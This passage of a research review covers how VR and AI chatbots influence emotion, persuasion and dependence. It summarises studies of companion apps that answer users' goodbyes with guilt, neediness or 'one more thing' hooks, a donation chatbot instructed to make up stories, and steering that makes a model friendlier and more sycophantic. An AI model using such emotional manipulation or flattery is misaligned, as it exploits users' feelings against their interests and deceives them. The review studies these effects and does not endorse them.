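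Gromer and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by varying both presence and fear. Their 49 participants, all somewhat afraid of heights, spent a minute in a virtual forest, a minute at the edge of a canyon 30 metres deep, and then another minute in the forest. Half saw detailed rocks and trees and heard sounds, while the rest saw crude shapes in silence.

The detailed version raised presence in the first forest scene from 43.6 to 60.0 out of 100 (d = 0.66), but it did not make people significantly more afraid at the canyon. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on fear. The crude version also surrounded the wearer and followed their head movements, which may be enough to frighten someone who dislikes heights. Standing at the canyon raised presence in both groups, so fear also increased presence. Participants who felt more present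 in the detailed forest at the start were later more afraid at the canyon, which suggests that some people are generally more responsive to virtual scenes.

Watching a scene in a headset rather than on a screen can strengthen some emotions and weaken others. In *It is not real until it feels real*, 107 people watched a video of a theft and assault in one of the two media. The headset group reported more guilt (d = 0.52), but the screen group reported more anger (d = 0.56) and hate (d = 0.46). The medium seems to make little difference for calming scenes. *A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects* covers seven studies that compared virtual nature in a headset with nature on a flat screen. None of the five that measured anxiety found a significant difference, and neither did any of the four that measured stress.

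Presence is a poor measure of emotional harm because fear depends heavily on what the scene contains and who is viewing it, and presence may be partly a result of the fear.

### Persuasion in a headset

*Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) is one of the broadest reviews of persuasion in virtual reality. It combines 85 studies with a total of 11,746 participants, who experienced media such as a documentary about a refugee child or a simulation of racism from the victim's point of view. The studies measured empathy, attitudes, intentions and helpful behaviour towards the group shown. The table gives the results for studies that compared one medium with another. The effect size is Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

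| Comparison | Effect size (g) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Headset v. ordinary screen | 0.53 | Yes |
| Headset v. screen on which viewers could look around | 0.28 | No (p = 0.08) |
| Headset v. text, without three outlying results | 0.30 | Yes |
| Phone in a cardboard viewer v. less immersive media | 0.15 | No |

The smaller figure in the second row may mean that part of the headset's advantage comes from letting people choose where to look, which a flat screen can also allow. But the estimates are imprecise, and results varied widely between studies.

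Across the studies, immersive media had a larger effect on empathy (g = 0.48) and intentions (g = 0.47) than on behaviour (g = 0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only nine studies measured behaviour, usually as a donation. The effect was 0.53 for scenes about racism, migration and refugees, but only 0.09 for scenes about groups that viewers may blame for their own hardship, such as people with addictions. Most participants were students, and in the few studies of the general public the effect was not statistically significant.

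Two other reviews also found the effect. Ma and colleagues found small positive effects of immersive stories on empathy and persuasion. Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe, in *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality*, found that virtual reality changed social attitudes more than non-immersive media did. But Canet and Marin-Garcia drew on many of the experiments in both reviews, so the three reviews' findings are not independent.

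It is less clear why headsets persuade. Mhaidli and Schaub report two proposals from research on advertising. An immersive advertisement may put people in a good mood, which lowers their resistance, or it may keep them too busy to evaluate the claims. Either would be manipulation, because it weakens a person's reasoning. But Canet and Marin-Garcia point out that a busy scene can also distract people from the message, especially those who have never worn a headset.

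In *Does VR take it all?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined 28 experiments on health messages and found that virtual reality was moderately more persuasive than flat media, but that spatial presence did not directly influence persuasion. Presence therefore does not seem to fully explain the effect, and a designer could make a scene feel more real without making its message more convincing.

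#### How long the effect lasts

Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken immediately after the experience, so their figures cannot show whether the effect lasts. *Building long-term empathy* followed people for eight weeks after they had imagined becoming homeless or experienced a simulation of it. Those who had used virtual reality kept more positive attitudes towards homeless people, and more of them signed a petition supporting measures to help. But self-reported empathy was just as high after less immersive versions of the exercise.

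Mhaidli and Schaub cite a less favourable result from advertising, an experiment in which virtual-reality advertisements worked better than videos at first, but people's intention to buy fell significantly over time. The two results are compatible, because taking the part of a homeless person may give someone a reason to think differently about homelessness, while enjoying an advertisement gives them little to remember once the novelty has gone.

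### False memories and after-effects

The best-known experiment on false memories in virtual reality was a small study of 55 preschool and elementary-school children, reported in 2009 by the psychologists Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson. The children heard about events that had never happened to them, such as swimming with whales. Some then watched a virtual double of themselves take part in the event, while others watched a virtual version of another child, imagined the event, or did nothing in particular. Among the older children, seeing the double led to more false memories than doing nothing, but so did imagining the event. The preschoolers were about equally likely to form false memories in every group.

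The study divided children between two age groups and four conditions, leaving only about seven in each combination, so it could not measure the size of these effects with any precision. It also doesn't show that virtual reality is more dangerous than an instruction to imagine something. Chatbots can distort adults' memories with text alone, so a headset is not necessary. Virtual reality might still make a suggestion last longer in memory, because it can help people remember accurate information. Makransky and Mayer (2022), in *Benefits of Taking a Virtual Field Trip in Immersive Virtual Reality*, sent 102 middle-school students on a virtual trip to Greenland. Students who wore headsets remembered more than those who watched a flat video, both immediately (d = 0.61) and in a later test (d = 0.70). The lessons contained no false details, so the study did not test whether headsets would make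 those easier to remember too.

Fear in virtual reality can fade quickly. When Gromer and colleagues' participants returned from the virtual canyon to the forest, their fear ratings were no higher than on their first visit. After they took off the headset, their average scores on a general anxiety questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80 were 2 to 4 points higher than before the experiment. The volunteers were mildly fearful and had spent one minute at the canyon's edge, so the result may not apply to someone with a severe phobia or to a much more distressing scene.

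Repeated exposure to the same frightening scene usually reduces fear, which is why therapists use it, though they control the pace. An adaptive system might keep its user afraid by introducing something new each time they calmed down. Experiments with fixed scenes cannot show whether this would happen.

In 2010, Frederick Aardema and colleagues reported that people felt more detached, and less present in the real world, after a session in virtual reality than before it. Scholars have also warned that people might become addicted to virtual worlds that seem better than their own lives. Single-session experiments cannot show whether the detachment lasts or builds up with heavy use, or whether people become addicted.

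### A forecast of manipulative advertising

Mhaidli and Schaub tried to predict how advertisers might misuse extended reality, which covers virtual reality and augmented reality (digital images added to a view of the real world). They started with existing manipulative practices, asked how extended reality could make each one worse, and wrote seven short scenarios. From these they derived five mechanisms.

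| Mechanism | Example from the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Misleading experience marketing | An app shows a sofa in the customer's living room, looking better than the real one |
| Inducing artificial emotions | An army recruits teenagers with a thrilling game about a soldier's day |
| Targeting people when they are vulnerable | Smart glasses detect that the wearer is hungry and direct him past a fast-food restaurant |
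| Emotional manipulation through hyperpersonalisation | A realistic copy of a woman's brother persuades her to make a risky investment |
| Distorting reality | Smart glasses hide signs of poverty so that the economy seems to be doing well |

The scenarios are a forecast and provide no evidence that any mechanism works. Mhaidli and Schaub acknowledge that little was known about whether the scenarios would come true or how they would affect consumers. The later finding that a headset raised guilt but not anger suggests that advertisers cannot count on immersion to strengthen whichever emotion they want. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that personal data added little to political persuasion, but their data were facts such as age and party, which are very different from a brother's face and voice.

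Wei and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the third mechanism, although their chatbot adjusted its tone throughout the conversation rather than waiting for a moment of weakness. The researchers told participants about the hidden sensing halfway through the session. The chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 on the seven-point scale, but there was no clear evidence that people's opinions became harder to change. One participant said that even after being told, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

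Telling people about sensors may therefore lower their opinion of a chatbot without protecting them from its influence. This differs from the experiment in which people who knew that a chatbot was meant to persuade them were less persuaded. Knowing that a chatbot has their heart rate does not obviously give people a reason to doubt its arguments, as knowing its persuasive purpose does. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, though, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings.

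### Language-model characters, voice and video

A few studies have put language-model characters into virtual reality, so that the content changes with each user. Most of these studies are small, and some looked for benefits instead of harm.

*Can Code Outlove Blood?* asked participants to play a verbally abusive parent to a virtual child whose words came from a language model. The child's rebellious language or slamming of the door reminded some of them of their own past. Eight found the model's calmer phrasing supportive and soothing, while others compared it to a textbook or a psychologist. The findings come from interviews without a comparison group, so they show that such a character can bring back personal memories but not how often it would help or distress people.

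*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared an avatar with a text chatbot inside a virtual app store. Both helped the 21 participants rule out apps with unacceptable data practices. The avatar interested some people more and gave them a stronger sense of company, but text was better for careful review at their own pace. This is a reason to expect speech to be harder to scrutinise than writing, since a listener cannot easily go back over a sentence. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) examines how an agent's attentive language and its copying of the user's movements affect how empathic it seems during spoken conversation in virtual reality. Like *Can Code Outlove Blood?* (2025), it concerns how people experience a character more than whether they come to harm.

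Most people encounter AI-generated voices and faces on an ordinary screen. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The avatars and the chatbot all had the same environmental facts. Participants then chose between pairs of products in a simulated shop.

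People who had talked to any of the four avatars chose more sustainable products than people who had used the text chatbot or had no conversation, and the avatars did not differ significantly from one another. The text chatbot seems to have had hardly any effect, because the avatars' advantage over it was about as large as their advantage over no conversation. The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, which had similar instructions and no special persona. But these two conditions differed in a face, a voice and the act of speaking aloud, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

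About half the participants returned two months later, with another session in between. By then, only the whale group still chose significantly more sustainable products than the group that had no conversation, and it did not significantly outperform every other avatar group. Other research has found no advantage for a face or voice. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in which text, voice and avatar versions of a chatbot had similar effects, and another in which a visible character increased people's sense of presence but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

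The findings on vividness probably carry over best to AI-generated video, which can show the same kinds of scenes as the films in these experiments. They carry over less well to voice, where the feeling of being with somebody may matter more than the feeling of being somewhere, and least to text, which depends on narrative transportation. Separating the effects of vividness and adaptation would take an experiment with four groups, each receiving either a fixed or an adaptive message, on either a screen or a headset. If adaptation made more difference in the headset than on the screen, the two would be reinforcing each other, and adding their separate effects would underestimate the risk.

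## How AI systems arouse emotion to influence people

A chatbot can change how its user feels through tone alone, and some companion apps use emotional messages to keep people talking after they say goodbye. Experiments show that such messages can alter mood and prolong conversations. It is much less certain that the change in mood causes people to talk for longer, and few studies have tracked people's feelings after the chat ends.

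### From a guess about mood to a change in judgement

Emotional influence can work as a loop. The AI system infers the user's mood from their words, voice, face or pulse, and picks a tone for its reply, such as soothing or urgent. The reply changes how the user feels, which affects how they judge the next message. The user's answer then gives the system new clues about their mood. For example, if a chatbot makes someone anxious about a rash, they may accept an expensive consultation without comparing prices.

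*Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) describes vendors who say their systems can gauge emotion from text, voice patterns or facial expressions and adjust their persuasion accordingly. The commentary gives no evidence that these systems detect emotions accurately.

Wei and colleagues built such a loop for their headset experiment. They did not test whether the model's guesses about emotion were right, but even a wrong guess can change the tone of a reply. With emotion sensing on, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Their negative feelings were only slightly stronger (p = 0.050), and their self-rated arousal did not differ significantly. There is therefore little sign that the chatbot became more persuasive by arousing emotion.

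A full test would randomly assign the chatbot's tone, measure the user's mood before and after each reply, and check whether the change in mood affected how they judged the next message. Such experiments are hard to find.

### Mirroring, amplifying and creating a feeling

A user might tell a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday. If the chatbot replies that this must have hurt, it mirrors a feeling she has probably already expressed. If it adds that her sister has never cared about her, it may amplify the hurt. The chatbot could also create a feeling to get her to comply, which psychologists call induction. For instance, if she had only mentioned her sister in passing, the chatbot might suggest that the sister is avoiding her and then offer a paid session to talk about it.

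In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) used software to score each message in more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. Users had posted the conversations on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots partly mirrored users' joy, sadness and anger, and mirrored joy the most. When a user's score for joy was 0.10 higher, the chatbot's next score for joy was about 0.033 higher, compared with 0.017 for sadness and 0.011 for anger. Chatbots also expressed less anger and disgust than users did, and more joy, optimism and sadness.

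Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots also amplify emotion, because the chatbot's emotion score rose above the chatbots' average after a user's first strong outburst. But mirroring would produce the same result. To show amplification, the study would have needed to find that users felt more strongly after the chatbot's reply than after a neutral one, and it made no such comparison. Users were the first to express seven of the eight emotions strongly, which suggests that the chatbots mostly reacted. However, the screenshots averaged only five or six messages, and people tend to share unusual exchanges, so the data could easily miss feelings that built up slowly.

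Verbal mirroring may convey empathy better than copying a person's movements. In *Listening and Mirroring*, a virtual-reality counsellor seemed more empathic when its replies reflected what the user had said and felt, but copying the user's movements did not directly raise empathy ratings.

### A pessimistic chatbot that asks for money

*The Bots of Persuasion* reports an experiment on inducing feelings. 360 adults from the UK and the EU talked for three minutes to a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each tested on about 45 participants. Each personality was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic versions were instructed to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, and all eight were instructed to make up realistic data or stories. Participants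 then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

| Outcome | Pessimistic compared with optimistic chatbots |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness of participant's mood | 1.85 points lower |
| Participant's sense of control | 1.17 points lower |
| Participant's own arousal | No significant difference |
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.22 points lower |
| Perceived competence of the chatbot | 0.37 points lower |
| Donation | Higher, but only marginally significant (p = 0.05) |

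The pessimistic tone clearly made people feel worse, but the evidence that it made them more generous is weak. Tone explained only about 1% of the variation in donations, and because the researchers also tested authority and reasoning style, one borderline result in three tests could easily be due to chance. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = 0.07).

The researchers suggest that people in a bad mood may help others in order to feel better, which is known as negative-state relief. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the pessimistic tone raised donations by lowering people's mood. Their data offer little support for this explanation, since participants in a better mood donated more, by about €0.52 for each point of pleasantness. If mood affected donations at that rate, the pessimistic tone would have reduced donations by almost €1. However,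 participants reported their mood after donating, so giving may have improved it. The pessimistic chatbots may also have raised donations by making the animals' need seem more urgent, which would not require a bad mood.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

The end of a conversation is an obvious moment for a chatbot to use emotion. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat data, and more often in longer conversations. They then held short chats with six companion apps, sending each app 200 farewells after only four exchanges of messages, and counted the emotionally manipulative replies.

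| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers report that chatbots replied manipulatively to an average of 37% of goodbyes, but this excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

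Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. The audit does not show why the other apps behaved differently. Their developers may have asked for this behaviour, or the models may have learned it in training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, some of which may have been designed to be clingy.

#### How much longer people stayed

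To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could either leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
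| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation significantly longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing had the largest effect (d = 1.02 for time), although it added less than a minute and a half. It also left the conversation unfinished, while the neutral reply ended it, so part of the difference may reflect how people would respond to any acquaintance who said the same thing when they tried to leave.

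Participants said goodbye when the software told them that their required time was over, and they picked the farewell from a list, so staying longer did not necessarily go against their wishes. But among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they were leaving.

#### Pleasure, curiosity or anger

People seem to have stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. The effect was much the same after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one.

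In the first experiment, anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, probably because people wrote short replies to object. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, even though some of the companion's replies seemed designed to make people feel guilty. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that people in policy conversations changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt. Guilt might work better on people who have talked to the same companion regularly for a long time.

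Many people also kept talking out of politeness. Of the 250 who wrote back, 43% were polite about leaving, including some whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm.

The evidence on curiosity and anger is weaker than the evidence that people stayed in the chat. Participants rated their feelings only after the chat had ended, by thinking back to the farewell. Someone who had stayed to hear the secret might have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

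The tactic that kept people longest, the promise of one more thing, also seemed to harm the company least. When 1,137 other people read one of these farewells, the needy and coercive replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app. That promise did not make them significantly more inclined to do so, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies that fear losing customers may therefore drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. HBS AI Institute's summary of the research, *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting if they sense manipulative intent, which gives users some defence.

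### Voice, video and mood-sensing systems

A synthetic voice can convey emotion through tone alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested the effect of tone on 36 young Chinese adults, using recordings of a female voice in Mandarin. A moderately emotional tone raised their intention to buy a product from 3.12 to 3.76 out of 7, while an exaggerated one had no significant effect. When participants chose between pieces of information, an emotional tone raised the share who picked the targeted false one from 27% to 82%.

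These results do not show that the voice worked by arousing emotion, because Zhang and colleagues measured choices, intentions and trust, not feelings. An authoritative tone increased how often participants chose false information by about as much, from 23% to 77%, so the targeted option may simply have stood out. In another task, an emotional tone lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47 when participants judged the credibility of reviews. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a speaking chatbot was more persuasive than a control conversation among 24 people, but it also did not measure emotion.

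Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to analyse 398,707 everyday conversations and found most kinds of emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. This may be because people choose voice when they already want to talk about their feelings.

A trial within the same project avoided this problem by randomly assigning 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for 28 days. The engaging voice produced more emotional language than the neutral one, but users did not consistently respond with more emotion. Text replies contained emotional language more often than replies in either voice. The trial's main outcomes were loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use, so it provides more evidence about attachment than about momentary arousal.

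Research on mood-sensing has often focused on how users perceive the system. *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026) tested a virtual-reality character that received information about the user's tone of voice. Participants spoke scripted, mostly neutral sentences in a happy, sad or angry voice, which let the researchers separate the effect of tone from that of words. Because the anger was acted, the experiment could not show how such a character affects someone who is really angry.

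The evidence is thinnest for AI-generated video. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) paired 21 generated videos with 21 human-made ones to study whether people can tell them apart and would share them. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) compared real and synthetic video on vividness, liking and attention. Trials that record distress or bodily arousal while people watch generated video are hard to find, as are trials of persuasive systems that read faces.

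### Calming replies and welcome excitement

A few studies of conversational systems have directly measured people's bodily responses, and none gives clear evidence of harm. *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) found that skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose higher and faster when people talked to an empathetic agent. The researchers think people may have found the conversation more joyful and engaging, but some participants said it made them nervous, which could also explain the rise.

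Two studies of social robots and chatbots found no increase in heart rate during conversations. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), heart rate stayed stable across all conditions, with no significant difference before, during and after the conversations. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of chatbots for managing stress, 30 people who used a chatbot informed by smart ring data had lower heart rates during their conversations, but this may only be because people sit still while they chat. Their mood also improved, as did the mood of people who used a comparison chatbot. Both chatbots offered guided reflection and brief exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. These may have helped, but the study does not establish that the chatbot caused either change.

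Some users report larger benefits. Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with relieving suicidal thoughts. Such reports cannot show what would have happened without the app, but they are a reason not to treat every emotional reply as a risk. Requiring chatbots to answer grief in a flat tone might prevent some manipulation but leave distressed people worse off.

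### When arousal becomes a harm

Whether emotional arousal is harmful depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, whether the person agreed to it, and whether someone uses it against the person's interests. Even mild arousal can be harmful. For example, mild curiosity can be enough to sell a lonely person a subscription they cannot afford. Secretly reading a person's mood to exploit it is a process harm, and distress that keeps the person awake that night is an outcome harm.

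The main experiments measured only some of these conditions.

| Study | Intensity | Duration | Consent | Person's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Bots of Persuasion* | Self-rated mood and arousal | Not followed after the session | Not tested | Donation of virtual money |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Self-rated anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment | Length of the chat, not of the feeling | Not tested, though users had said goodbye | Extra time spent |
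| Wei and colleagues | Self-rated mood and arousal | Not followed after the session | Sensing hidden, then disclosed | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Intensity of the voice, not of the feeling | Not followed after the session | Not tested | Buying intentions and trust in false claims |

The most obvious gap in the research is how long the emotional effects last. *MEM-STRESS* recorded heart rate over as many as 13 sessions, but with a chatbot designed to calm people. Researchers could learn more by asking participants about their mood before a manipulative conversation, straight afterwards and again the next day. This would still miss the effect of repetition. An app that delays one goodbye by a minute may do little damage, but nobody has measured what happens to people who go through this every night.

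## Emotional dependence and reliance on AI advice

In a four-week trial, chatbots that behaved like friends left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship, but did not improve their mental health or make them less lonely. Other experiments suggest that advice from a flattering chatbot can change how people see their other relationships. Some studies found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, though in one trial a chatbot helped new students less than texting a fellow student did. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

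### Use, attachment, dependence and reliance

A widower who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening is a heavy user. If he also feels close to it and would miss it, he is attached, which may do him no harm. He becomes emotionally dependent if an outage leaves him distraught, or if he stops visiting his daughter because he would rather chat. People can also rely on a chatbot's advice without feeling anything for it, as when someone asks it whether to leave her job and then does what it suggests.

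Research measures often fail to separate reliance on advice from emotional attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured "reliance" with one score that combined acting on the AI's advice with wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. The second is closer to attachment than to reliance on advice.

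Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before their trial. A third (33%) had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used apps designed for companionship.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, as when people return to a café because they enjoy it. But someone with a drug addiction may crave the drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it, and a gambler may keep playing long after it stops being fun.

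A widening gap between wanting and liking is a warning sign because people normally stop doing something when they enjoy it less. If wanting holds steady or grows while liking falls, a person may keep spending time on something that no longer does them much good. Continued use is then poor evidence that they benefit, which matters for companies that treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction. The farewell messages that kept people chatting out of curiosity, without raising their enjoyment, may show the same gap on a small scale.

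The gap does not prove harm, since in a long marriage excitement often fades while attachment deepens, and both partners may be better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tracked whether people felt understood by the AI and whether their health improved.

### A trial with adjustable friendliness

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's friendliness in small, even steps, much as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

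h′ = h + λv,

where h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and λ for a multiplier that sets its strength. With λ at zero, the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, meaning that it jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows a personal interest in them. A negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

To find v, the researchers assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v in training until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding replies less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify.

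The study used steering rather than a simpler written instruction to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

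Steering the model to be friendlier also raised its score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its friendlier chatbots were probably also more sycophantic. Some of the effects attributed to friendliness may therefore have come from the chatbots agreeing with users more.

In the main trial, UK adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 completed the trial. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

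The table compares the two friendlier settings with the two colder ones, averaged over the four weeks or measured at the end.

| Outcome | Effect of friendlier settings, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
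| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People became more attached to the friendlier chatbots without finding them more useful. They also became slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious (+4.9 points), an effect that did not appear after a single session.

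#### The peak at a moderate setting

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes as exposure to its suspected cause increases. In this trial, the curves for engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people may feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that gushes or reminisces about its childhood may put people off in a similar way.

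With only five settings, the location of the peak is approximate, but attachment peaked below the warmest setting, so a developer who tones down an extremely effusive chatbot may make people more attached to it. Comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have underestimated how much friendliness can affect attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the ten-point scale. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model scored about the same as their own chatbot at λ = 0.28. That is more than halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment. Newer models have since been released, so the figure may not describe current ones.

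#### Falling pleasure and growing sadness

In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendlier chatbots had fallen slightly and ratings of the colder ones had risen.

By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with friendlier chatbots. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier versions, whereas one would expect people in a deepening friendship to feel more understood.

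Kirk and colleagues found that separation distress rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. This pattern was more common among people who talked to a friendlier chatbot than among those who talked to a colder one, with about one additional case for every 23 people. The difference was larger between friendly chats about emotional topics and cold chats about policy, with one additional case for every 11 people, or about nine percentage points.

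Kirk and colleagues classified people by the direction of their trends, so the 23% could include people whose liking dipped only very slightly, and it is not an estimate of how many became dependent. They measured separation distress with one statement about feeling sad, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some may simply have been sorry that the study was ending. This is less of a problem for the comparison between friendly and cold chatbots, since both groups faced the same ending.

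Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behaviour. This measure depended least on self-report, but its results were also the least clear. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% accepted. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had had a single session, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Friendlier chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than colder ones on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

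#### Wellbeing and memory

Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Friendlier chatbots changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations compared with colder ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even a conventionally small effect of 0.2, whether good or bad. People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendlier chatbot, but this advantage shrank over the month.

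The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal problems ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with the single-session trial suggests the policy group improved while the other group stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore think that discussing personal problems displaced something better rather than doing direct damage. It also raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a friendly manner did.

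Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect. Participants noticed the difference, rating its recall of earlier conversations 83.6 out of 100 with a memory and 33.0 without one. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable or engaging, and it did not affect participants' health. It made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend (+3.0 points), but a friendly manner had a much larger effect. The five-day DeepMind trial also found that personalisation did not make people feel closer to a chatbot.

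A chatbot's friendly manner may make people feel that it knows them, and real memory may add little to that feeling. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, the friendlier versions scored 13.2 points higher for personalisation. This evidence suggests that limiting simulated affection would do more to prevent attachment than banning stored memories.

### Random assignment and time spent in the MIT and OpenAI trial

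*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the 28-day trial that compared ChatGPT in text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics such as a treasured memory, practical topics such as budgeting, or whatever they liked.

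None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial, report that the 10% of participants who used the chatbot most had less social contact at the end of the study and scored higher for dependence and problematic use.

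Only the first of these results comes from random assignment. Participants chose whether to spend more time with the chatbot, so something else, such as a break-up during the study, could have made them both chat more and feel lonelier.

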